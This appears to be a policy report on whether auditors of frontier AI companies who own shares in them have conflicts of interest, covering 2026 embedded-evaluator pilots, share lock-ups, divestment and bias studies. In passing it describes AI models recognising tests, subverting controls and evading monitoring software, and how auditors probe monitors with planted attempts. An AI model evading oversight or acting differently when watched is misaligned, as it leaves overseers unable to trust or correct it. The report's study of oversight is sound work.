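# Auditors of frontier AI companies who own shares in them: conflicts of interest and safeguards

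## What is an audit of an AI company, and why does it matter who owns shares?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2026 some of them began to let outside experts check how they build and control these systems, and six companies have now promised to hire an external auditor. The companies' own staff have much of the knowledge these checks require, and those who leave may still own shares in their former employer.

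Suppose an engineer spent four years at one of these companies, building the software that monitors its AI systems for misbehaviour. She now works for an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems or reviews how developers handle them, and it is about to audit her old employer. She still owns shares in that company worth more than her house. She knows which logs the monitoring software never kept and which alarms her colleagues used to ignore. An auditor without her history might need months to find that out, or might miss it. But if the audit goes badly and investors react by selling, she loses money. The audit team is stronger with her on it, but her shares give readers of the report a reason to doubt it, however honestly she works.

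### What an auditor examines

People in the AI industry use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. Verifying means confirming that a particular statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluating is broader and includes any measurement or analysis of the systems and the organisation that runs them. The rest of this report uses this definition because it is the clearest available, although several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators that could carry out such audits and so have some stake in the field's growth.

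An audit of a frontier AI company covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of an AI system (for example, in a cyberattack), behaviour that its developer did not intend, theft of a model or of users' data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors look for these risks in the company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. They therefore examine matters that testing a chatbot would not reveal, such as who can overrule the safety team or what happens to a model that the company uses only in-house.

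A single model test is much narrower than an audit. The tester sets a model some tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and records how often it succeeds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with outsiders testing only the finished model shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around the model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence. Apollo is an evaluator that wants to work inside AI companies, so it is arguing for its own services, but the second point in particular is hard to dispute, because testing a model can't show whether anyone reads the safety alerts.

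METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assesses both single models and whole companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of single models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, separately from its reviews of companies. For one of those reviews, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

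It is debatable whether even this counts as an audit. METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it may be too early to talk about auditing at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an audit of an AI company depends far more on judgement than a count of warehouse stock does, and judgement is the part of an audit that a personal interest can most easily influence.

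### Access, and the people who rely on the result

The non-public material can include a model's internal workings, records of its training, how the company divides computing power between projects, the minutes of its governing bodies and interviews with staff. Some of this would be valuable to a competitor or a thief. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a company might show its most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is sensible, but if only two people on a team of ten may read a file, the audit depends on those two being impartial, and their colleagues cannot check them.

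They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Customers, insurers, investors and governments can all use the results of an audit. A hospital or ministry that wants to adopt an AI system usually cannot examine the developer itself, and an insurer needs to estimate the risk before it can set a price. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers who pass rigorous audits will gain an advantage in the market, especially with governments and regulated industries. If they are right, an audit can change the value of a company's shares. Those who rely on an audit may also see much less of it than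 the company does, because under the same proposal the board and executives receive the full report, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version.

### Auditors, shares and remedies

A lead auditor is the person or organisation responsible for an audit's scope, conclusions and report, such as a research director who decides what the team will examine and signs the result. Everyone else who works on the audit is a supporting auditor, such as a security specialist who joins for two weeks to find out whether an intruder could copy the company's models. The difference matters because a lead auditor can shape every finding, while the specialist may influence only one chapter, though that influence may reach further if the chapter is widely read.

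The engineer's shares are direct equity, which is a claim on one particular company. Options to buy the company's shares also count, as does a family trust that holds little besides those shares. Indirect equity is exposure to a company through another investment, such as a pension invested in an index fund that includes Google's parent company, Alphabet. Shares in Amazon are a less obvious example, because Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

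The engineer and her employer can deal with her shares in several ways. Disclosure means reporting them, and it matters a great deal who is told, because a confidential form informs only her employer, while the audit report informs everyone who reads it. Recusal means her employer keeps her off this audit, or out of a particular decision within it, and perhaps gives her another company to examine. Divestment means disposing of the shares in a way that ends her benefit from them, so moving them into her husband's name would not count. She could, for example, sell them or give them to a charity before the audit begins.

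### Actual and apparent conflicts

A conflict of interest exists when a personal interest could influence someone's professional judgement, or could reasonably appear to. If the engineer grades her old company's monitoring software while she owns shares in the company, she has an actual conflict. Saying so is not an accusation, because the conflict exists even if she is scrupulous and grades the software more harshly than anyone else would.

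Now suppose she sold all her shares in the spring, but nobody outside her employer knows, and her public profile still describes her as an early employee of the company. She no longer gains or loses from the result, but a reasonable reader of the report would suspect that she does. Her conflict of interest is now only apparent. In many fields this would matter little, because a sceptical reader could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

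Readers of an AI audit often cannot do that. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers received one group's interpretation of material they could not see.

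Such readers can still consider who made the judgement. If, hypothetically, a member of an audit team like this had owned shares in the company, nobody outside could tell whether the shares had tipped a close call. Disclosing that she had sold them would easily remove that doubt, even if the evidence could not be published. Appearances therefore deserve more weight here than in a field with open data.

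They cannot settle everything, though. Almost any expert has some tie that a determined critic, or a company that disliked a tough auditor, could make look bad. The word "reasonably" in the definition therefore matters, and evaluators need a way to decide before an audit starts, when nobody yet knows whom the findings will please, what a reasonable reader would think.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

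Until the autumn of 2026, this was mostly a subject for policy papers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

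On 18 September, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they wrote, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator organisation, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Shares that an individual evaluator owns in an AI company are covered only by the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

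The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps. Among other things, each company would partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls work, and a board committee would review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

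Anthropic was the first to make its pledge concrete. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require the redaction of certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. It says they also need independence, which for Anthropic means, among other things, that they should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. The engineer with the shares therefore has the required expertise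 but is not independent by this standard.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four evaluators, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has placed its work under a four-month agreement. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
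- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. It sets its own priorities within the access that the two sides have agreed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
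- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

The terms that Apollo made public, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), show some of the limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI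 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

The accord gained deadlines in early December. Its six corporate signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. METR already has people working at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Six companies are now looking for auditors in the same few weeks, and the people who know these systems best often helped to build them.

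## Why do so many qualified people hold shares, and can they sell them?

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so someone who works at one for a few years usually leaves owning some. How easily she can sell them before an audit depends mainly on whether they trade on a stock exchange. Shares in Meta and in Google's parent company have traded for many years. Anthropic's have traded only since 19 November 2026, and most of its staff cannot yet sell the bulk of their shares. OpenAI is still private, so its shares do not trade on an exchange.

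### How staff come to own shares

A young company often cannot match the cash salaries at Google or Meta, so it offers recruits a stake in the company. This may be an option, which is a right to buy a share later at today's price, or a restricted stock unit, which is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has stayed long enough. For years OpenAI issued an unusual kind of stake called a profit participation unit, which gave its holder a slice of the company's future profits. OpenAI replaced these units with ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

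Employees earn such awards gradually, a process known as vesting. A common schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting before the first anniversary. Someone who leaves after two years keeps about half of the award, even if her next employer is an evaluator, and normally forfeits the rest.

Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, used Anthropic's filings to put its employees' holdings at about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83. An employee with 10,000 options at the average purchase price could therefore pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000.

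Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That average is a poor guide to what a typical engineer owns, because early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates that nearly everyone at the company became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 people had more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. These numbers come from a model of who probably owns what, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

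The shares' value also changes quickly. They closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days and a weekend later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Someone with 10,000 shares lost about $95,000 on paper, and no audit finding caused the drop.

Some shares give their holders no financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed, describes "Class E" stock for employees other than the founders, which lets them vote on a few matters but has no economic rights. An evaluator that asks people only whether they own shares would flag this stock but could miss an unexercised option worth millions. It would do better to ask what they gain or lose if the company's value changes.

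### How many people could do the work?

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many experts in frontier AI hold equity in the companies, but they gave no number, and nobody seems to have published one since. The closest figure is Cameron's "thousands" of current and former Anthropic employees who became paper millionaires, but most of them have no plans to become auditors and many would not be qualified. An evaluator needs to know how many people could do this work well, hold shares in the company under audit, and cannot or will not sell them. It could find out by surveying its own staff and applicants.

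METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. METR's team inside Anthropic and Apollo's team inside OpenAI each have six members. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had a team of that size, the audits would occupy 36 people, which is more than all the technical staff METR lists. Six people per company is probably too few, because a full audit covers much more than the models.

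OpenAI chose four evaluators for its pilot, including METR. If the other three had as many technical staff as METR, which is only a guess, the four would have about a hundred in total. Many of those people do research unrelated to auditing, and some specialise in a single technique, so the number who could lead an assessment of a whole company this winter is more likely to be in the dozens than the hundreds. This rough estimate leaves out government institutes, whose staff may not be free to work for a private auditor.

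Several of the best-known people in the field came from AI companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and the economist Tom Cunningham, now on METR's technical staff, also came from OpenAI. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, advised OpenAI on policy for years before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Former employees may have sold their shares, given them away or left before much had vested, so having worked at OpenAI is not evidence that someone still owns part of it. Only a disclosure would show whether any of these three does.

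### The cost of leaving shareholders out

Brundage and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with equity from the whole process could leave too few qualified auditors. Their argument depends on auditors needing inside knowledge like the engineer's, which no published standard contains. This knowledge soon goes out of date because the companies change their models and tools so often. The most useful recruits are therefore people who left recently, who are also the most likely to hold shares they have not had a chance to sell.

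The paper's list of possible audit providers extends beyond specialist AI evaluators to law firms, accounting firms, companies that test computer security by trying to break in, and government bodies. A large professional firm could run the audit and hire specialists for particular parts. The paper suggests that governments monitor whether there are enough auditors and, if not, pay for training or encourage new firms to enter. A wider pool would also bring a greater variety of methods and less dependence on any one organisation.

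How much this helps depends on the task. Security firms already know how to check whether an intruder could copy a file, including one that contains an AI model. An accountant can trace whether a company's safety team received the computing power it was promised. A lawyer can read board minutes to find out who had the authority to delay a release. University statisticians can judge whether a test had enough trials to support the claim based on it. But none of them would necessarily know whether a monitoring system would detect an AI model that was trying to avoid it, and experts in that are scarce. Training will help, but probably not before the accord's deadline of 31 December.

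Outsiders may also have financial ties. A partner in an accounting firm can own Anthropic shares now that anyone can buy them, and a professor may have advised a start-up in return for stock. Widening the pool makes it easier to find people without such holdings, but an evaluator would still have to ask each candidate about them.

The argument from scarcity is also weaker than it first appears, because a rule against owning shares excludes fewer people than a rule against former employees would. The engineer from Anthropic can join the audit of Anthropic if she sells all her shares. If she cannot sell, she can still use her general skills on an audit of Meta, although auditing a competitor of her old employer raises a separate problem. The team auditing Anthropic could also interview her about the missing logs and the ignored alarms, and people without a stake would assess what she said.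 An interview would recover some of her expertise with few drawbacks, but less than months of shared work would, since she may not know which of her memories matter until she sees the current system.

The case for letting shareholders audit is strongest when the company is private, the audit requires knowledge specific to that company, and nobody else can learn it in time. Letting shareholders audit a listed company is much harder to justify.

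### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's equity

A related question arises about the companies' own staff. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic to work on the character and values of its AI model, Claude. A critic publicly asked him why he was comfortable taking equity. The critic argued that people whose work might show that a model is unsafe to train further or release should first make sure they would not lose a fortune by saying so.

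Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and that it could bias a safety evaluation and give an employee a plain motive to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. But he was not willing to turn the money down casually. He could give much of it away, and he also valued the freedom it would bring and being able to help his family and pay for his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now, and to reconsider if his role or influence changed.

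Another Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half his equity to charity, thought that his shares had almost no effect on him. He could not recall thinking about them when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought his friends, his colleagues and the prestige of his job influenced him much more. A reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is weak evidence that the shares had no effect. The employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to take his word for it. This is a bigger problem for an auditor, whose job is to give judgements that outsiders can believe.

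One participant in the exchange also raised an argument for employees owning shares. If an employee wants the company to delay a profitable release, colleagues may listen more closely when they know the delay would cost her money too. This might work inside a company, where everyone knows roughly what everyone else owns, but it is unlikely to work on readers of an audit report. The participant thought so too, and preferred people who communicate with the outside world to be as visibly free of conflicts as possible.

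Carlsmith's most useful suggestion was that a company could pay its safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as their colleagues' packages. If it expected them to refuse their equity without replacing it, they would take a very large pay cut, and some good researchers would choose to make models more capable instead. Evaluators can avoid creating new holdings by paying their own staff in cash, but they face a similar problem with shares that new hires already own. A rule that forced them to sell at a bad time, or to forfeit shares they can't sell, would make the job more expensive for the people evaluators most want to hire.

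### Selling while the company is private

Staff at a private company usually have to wait for a company-run sale, often called a tender offer, rather than sell through a broker whenever they choose. In the sale, the company or investors it has approved buy shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold it, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so an auditor who needs to dispose of her shares by a deadline cannot make the company hold a sale in time.

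These sales do not always reduce a person's exposure. One participant in the Carlsmith discussion believed that many Anthropic staff had used the proceeds of earlier sales to buy more shares by exercising options, because this could greatly increase how much they could later give away. An evaluator that asked only whether a recruit had taken part in a sale would therefore learn very little about the recruit's exposure.

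The other way to sell is to a private buyer, which generally requires the company's consent. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, handles only transactions that the company has explicitly approved, according to its page *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic did not allow special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold an investment, to buy its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported in May that many claimed to own some anyway. Some had signed side agreements with authorised shareholders, which a company can hardly detect. Axios expected little enforcement, partly because the legal trouble might have delayed Anthropic's listing. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company also needs a shareholder's agreement to place new transfer restrictions on shares that person already holds.

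Side agreements make an auditor's financial interests harder to judge. Suppose the engineer had promised a vehicle of this kind all future gains on her shares in return for cash. Anthropic's register would still list her as the owner, although she would no longer gain if the price rose. The investor entitled to those gains would not appear on any register. If that investor were an auditor, the interest would be discovered only if the auditor honestly answered a well-written question about such agreements.

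OpenAI's staff still depend on these routes to sell their shares. Parekh (2026) reported in late October in the industry newsletter *AI* that the company was expected to list in 2027. Until then, former OpenAI employees have the strongest case for saying they would sell if they could.

### When a company controls its former employees' equity

OpenAI's treatment of people leaving the company in 2024 showed how equity can give a company power over those who hold it. That May, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company, in principle for life, or to mention the restriction. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted that OpenAI would handle very powerful AI responsibly, declined to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose made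 up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the clause from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their units. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Vox then published documents showing that OpenAI could also exclude people from its share sales, which could make a holding almost worthless without cancelling it. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

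No similar dispute at OpenAI has come to light since then, and the old clauses should not be taken as its present terms. But because of the episode, an evaluator should also ask any recruit from a private company whether her former employer can cancel, delay or block the sale of her shares. If it can, she may have a reason to please the company even if she doesn't care about its share price. She may also be contractually barred from publishing a harsh finding. If so, she should not be on the team until the company has released her in writing.

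### Selling after a listing

Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 20 November that its shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq the day before and that it had completed the offering. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million (around 2%) of the 1.13 billion shares in the offering. Nearly all other shareholders were subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Companies and their banks use lock-ups to prevent a rush of sales that would push the price down.

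Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table gives the early ones, as set out in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that become eligible for sale, at most |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million, for directors and officers other than the founders, and for current and former employees and consultants |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
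| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |

The first stage matters most for auditors because it explicitly included former employees, but it was small. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported a cap of 10% of what that whole group had under lock-up, which implies the group holds a little over three billion shares and options. By 2 February, the releases in the table will have freed about a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares and potential shares that the lock-up covers across all holders. More will follow roughly every two weeks after each set of results. MarketWatch's figures do not show how much any one person may sell at each stage.

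For most holders, the last restrictions end within 180 days of the prospectus, by mid-May 2027, and possibly sooner if Anthropic has published its first-quarter results. Canelakes reports that the founders may have to wait up to 365 days. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne. An engineer who left Anthropic with a large holding therefore could not count on being able to sell it all by the accord's deadline, even if she wanted to. She probably could by June, and the restrictions would then no longer be a good reason for keeping the shares.

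Insider trading law can also make selling difficult. US law generally forbids people to trade on important information that a company has not published, and an auditor with employee-like access receives such information almost every day. If the engineer joins the audit in January and can first sell her shares in May, selling them could expose her to an accusation of insider trading, while keeping them would leave her with the conflict of interest. She could reduce the risk by scheduling automatic sales before she learns anything confidential, which US rules permit under certain conditions. The simplest solution is to sell the shares before joining the audit. Evaluators should therefore ask about shares when they recruit people, months before they assign anyone to a company.

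The same difficulty arises with Google and Meta, even though their shares are publicly traded. A former Meta employee faces no lock-up, but if she doesn't consider her shares until she is auditing inside the company, it may be too late to sell them.

### Gifts, blind trusts and tax

Shareholders can give their shares to charity instead of selling them, and AI company staff have unusually strong reasons to do so. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its programme for donating equity, Canelakes reports. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share from newer staff. But someone who has only pledged shares still owns them, and can change her mind if their value rises. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and the company's own filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

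Once she has given the shares away, she no longer gains personally from them, but she may still want their price to rise. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that takes legal ownership of the shares and then follows the donor's suggestions about grants. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay there for years. If the fund keeps the shares and their price falls, less money is left for the causes the donor cares about. Similarly, the Anthropic employee who defended his equity said he already wanted the company to succeed because his colleagues would give far more money than he could to causes he supported. An evaluator that accepts gifts as a form of divestment would be wise to require that the fund sell the shares promptly.

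Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, went further. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. They are philanthropists, not auditors, and few engineers could afford to do the same.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what they are. If she puts Anthropic shares into the trust, she knows it holds them until the trustee begins to sell them and buy other investments, and the trustee can't sell locked-up shares any more than she could. Blind trusts suit a politician with a varied portfolio much better than an engineer whose wealth is nearly all in one company.

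Tax makes all of this slower. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a leaflet from a firm that sells financial advice to these employees, lists questions such as whether to exercise options before a listing, how much tax they might owe and when trading restrictions will allow a sale. Suppose the engineer exercises 10,000 options at $2.91 when the shares stand at $83. With a common type of option, US tax law treats the $800,900 difference as income. If federal and state taxes took 45% of it, she would owe about $360,000, and during a lock-up she could not sell enough shares to pay. Many companies also let options expire a few months after an employee leaves, so she may have faced this choice when she resigned.

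Even an auditor who is free to sell has a reason to wait, because the tax on any further gain is usually lower once she has held the shares for more than a year. US government officials who must sell for ethical reasons can postpone the tax, but private auditors don't get this relief. An evaluator could offer to cover part of the cost, but this would be expensive for a charity such as METR, and donors might reasonably object to paying millionaires' tax bills.

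In 2023 the British government appointed a wealthier investor, Ian Hogarth, to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and was chosen partly for that experience. He agreed to divest his personal holdings in companies that built the most general AI models or safety tools for them. Anthropic was private at the time, so a well-connected investor can evidently divest without a listing when a government is waiting for him to start work. An engineer with a few thousand options has much less bargaining power, and usually needs the company she is about to audit to approve the sale.

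## How could owning shares distort an audit?

An auditor who owns shares in the company she audits could soften a finding on purpose to protect the share price. She could also soften it without noticing, if the evidence is unclear and she hopes for a good result. And if the company controls when she can sell, she might try not to annoy it, even if she doesn't expect the audit to affect the price. Studies of accountants, stock analysts and drug advisers suggest that interests like these alter some people's judgement, but the effects are often small, and several studies found none.

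### Favour, bias and caution

Most obviously, an auditor who owns shares in a company could lie to protect their value, for example by reporting that a monitoring system works when she knows it fails. This is probably rare, because a colleague might find out, which would end her career. Lying also requires intent, so the threat of dismissal or prosecution can deter it.

Owning shares can bias an auditor without her intending or noticing it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections reads a log that could show either a harmless glitch or an AI model evading its monitor. If she hopes it is a glitch, the arguments for a glitch come to mind first, and she stops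 investigating sooner. She sincerely believes her conclusion, so making her promise to be honest would achieve very little.

How cautious an auditor is about criticizing a company she owns shares in depends on the company's power over those shares. In 2024, for example, OpenAI had the power to keep former employees out of its share sales. The company doesn't have to threaten her, because she already knows it will decide whether she can take part in the next sale. For a listed company, this worry mostly disappears once the lock-up ends and she can sell on the open market.

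### Where an auditor has the most discretion

Suppose the engineer leads the audit of her old employer and must first decide what to examine. The team has eight weeks, so she proposes to concentrate on whether an intruder could steal the company's models, which she knows are well guarded, and to leave the monitoring software for next year. Her report could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the monitoring software. The company might even suggest this plan, since developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, as Brundage and colleagues point out. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticises an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software, because the auditors let the company help frame their questions. An auditor who hopes for a good result has less reason to resist when a company tries to shape the audit.

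An auditor who owns shares could also favor the company through her choice of tests. To find out whether the monitoring software catches a misbehaving model, she could try 50 well-known tricks, most of which the software will catch, or give two specialists two weeks to invent new ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. This reduces the company's influence but gives more discretion to the auditor, including one who owns shares.

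Unconscious bias has the most room to affect an audit when the auditor interprets the results. If the software misses 6 of 100 planted attempts, for example, there is no accepted standard for deciding whether that is a minor gap or a serious failure, and an honest person could defend either view.

Caution is more likely to affect how findings are worded and published, because the company sees this and may know who was responsible. For example, the team could write that the monitoring "has some gaps" or that a capable model could evade it. Companies should have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, but an auditor who is worried about the next share sale may accept softer wording as though it were a factual correction. She may also agree too quickly to redactions the company requests. Even a short delay could be worth money to her if the report would otherwise appear just before she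 can sell, although selling on what she knew would usually be illegal.

An auditor relies most on her own judgement when setting the scope and interpreting the results, and bias in the scope is harder to detect. A second auditor can reread the logs and dispute the interpretation, but the report doesn't show which questions the first auditor left out. This is a good reason to worry more about a lead auditor's shares than a specialist's, since specialists usually join after the lead has set the scope.

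### Shares in a rival

An auditor who owns shares in a competitor might want the audited company to do badly. If an engineer who owns Anthropic shares audits Meta, a harsh report could lead some of Meta's customers to switch to Anthropic. She might choose tests that Meta is likely to fail, or describe an ordinary weakness in alarming terms. Readers could be slow to suspect her, because a harsh report looks independent.

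But her shares could also give her a reason to be lenient. A frightening discovery at Meta might lead governments to restrict every AI company, or investors to sell AI shares generally, and then she would lose money too. So a reader who knows about her Anthropic shares can't simply discount her report as too harsh.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an expert owns $3 million of shares in the company under audit and expects an adverse report to cut their value by 1%, so she would lose $30,000. Her colleague has $500,000 in an index fund that keeps 2% of its money in the company. His stake is therefore $10,000, and the same fall would cost him $100.

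| If an adverse report makes... | The expert loses | Her colleague loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the company's shares fall 0.1% | $3,000 | $10 |
| the company's shares fall 1% | $30,000 | $100 |
| the company's shares fall 10% | $300,000 | $1,000 |
| all AI shares fall 1%, and they make up 15% of the fund | $30,000 | $750 |

Nobody knows yet which row is most realistic, because investors have seen so few audits of AI companies. But in every row the expert loses at least 40 times as much as her colleague, which is a strong argument for treating direct and indirect equity differently.

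The auditor can expect to gain less than $30,000 by being lenient, because she doesn't decide the result alone. A lead auditor whose leniency made an adverse report 50 percentage points less likely would gain $15,000 on average, and a specialist whose leniency made it 5 points less likely would gain $1,500.

When a share price falls, an auditor can lose much more on options than on shares worth the same amount. An option to buy a share at $75 when the price is $83 would make her $8 if she used it today. A 1% fall in the share price would cut that gain by 83 cents, or about a tenth. An evaluator that asked only what her options were worth would underestimate how much she could lose from a small fall in the price.

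Her incentive also depends on how long she plans to keep the shares. Suppose she hides a flaw that has a 5% chance of causing an incident, and the incident would cut the share price by 30%. If she keeps her shares, hiding the flaw costs her $45,000 on average, more than the $30,000 she would lose by reporting it. A long-term owner may therefore want a strict audit. But if she plans to sell in a few months, someone else will probably bear that loss.

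The calculations so far leave out the company's power over her shares. If offending the company carried even a 2% chance that it would permanently bar her from share sales, making her $3 million stake practically worthless, her expected loss would be $60,000, twice what she would lose from the fall in price. The calculations also leave out how rich she is, whether her friends still work at the company and whether she hopes to return. And they depend on bias growing in proportion to the money at stake, which is far from certain.

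### Experiments on auditors' judgement

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases with no clear right answer to 139 auditors from the Big Four, the firms that dominate the industry. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the rest. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

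Even an imaginary client seemed to affect these auditors, although they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". But the evidence is not overwhelming, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant when the auditors worked out their own figures for the same cases. Working out their own figure before seeing the company's, rather than after, also made no significant difference, so that simple precaution may not help much.

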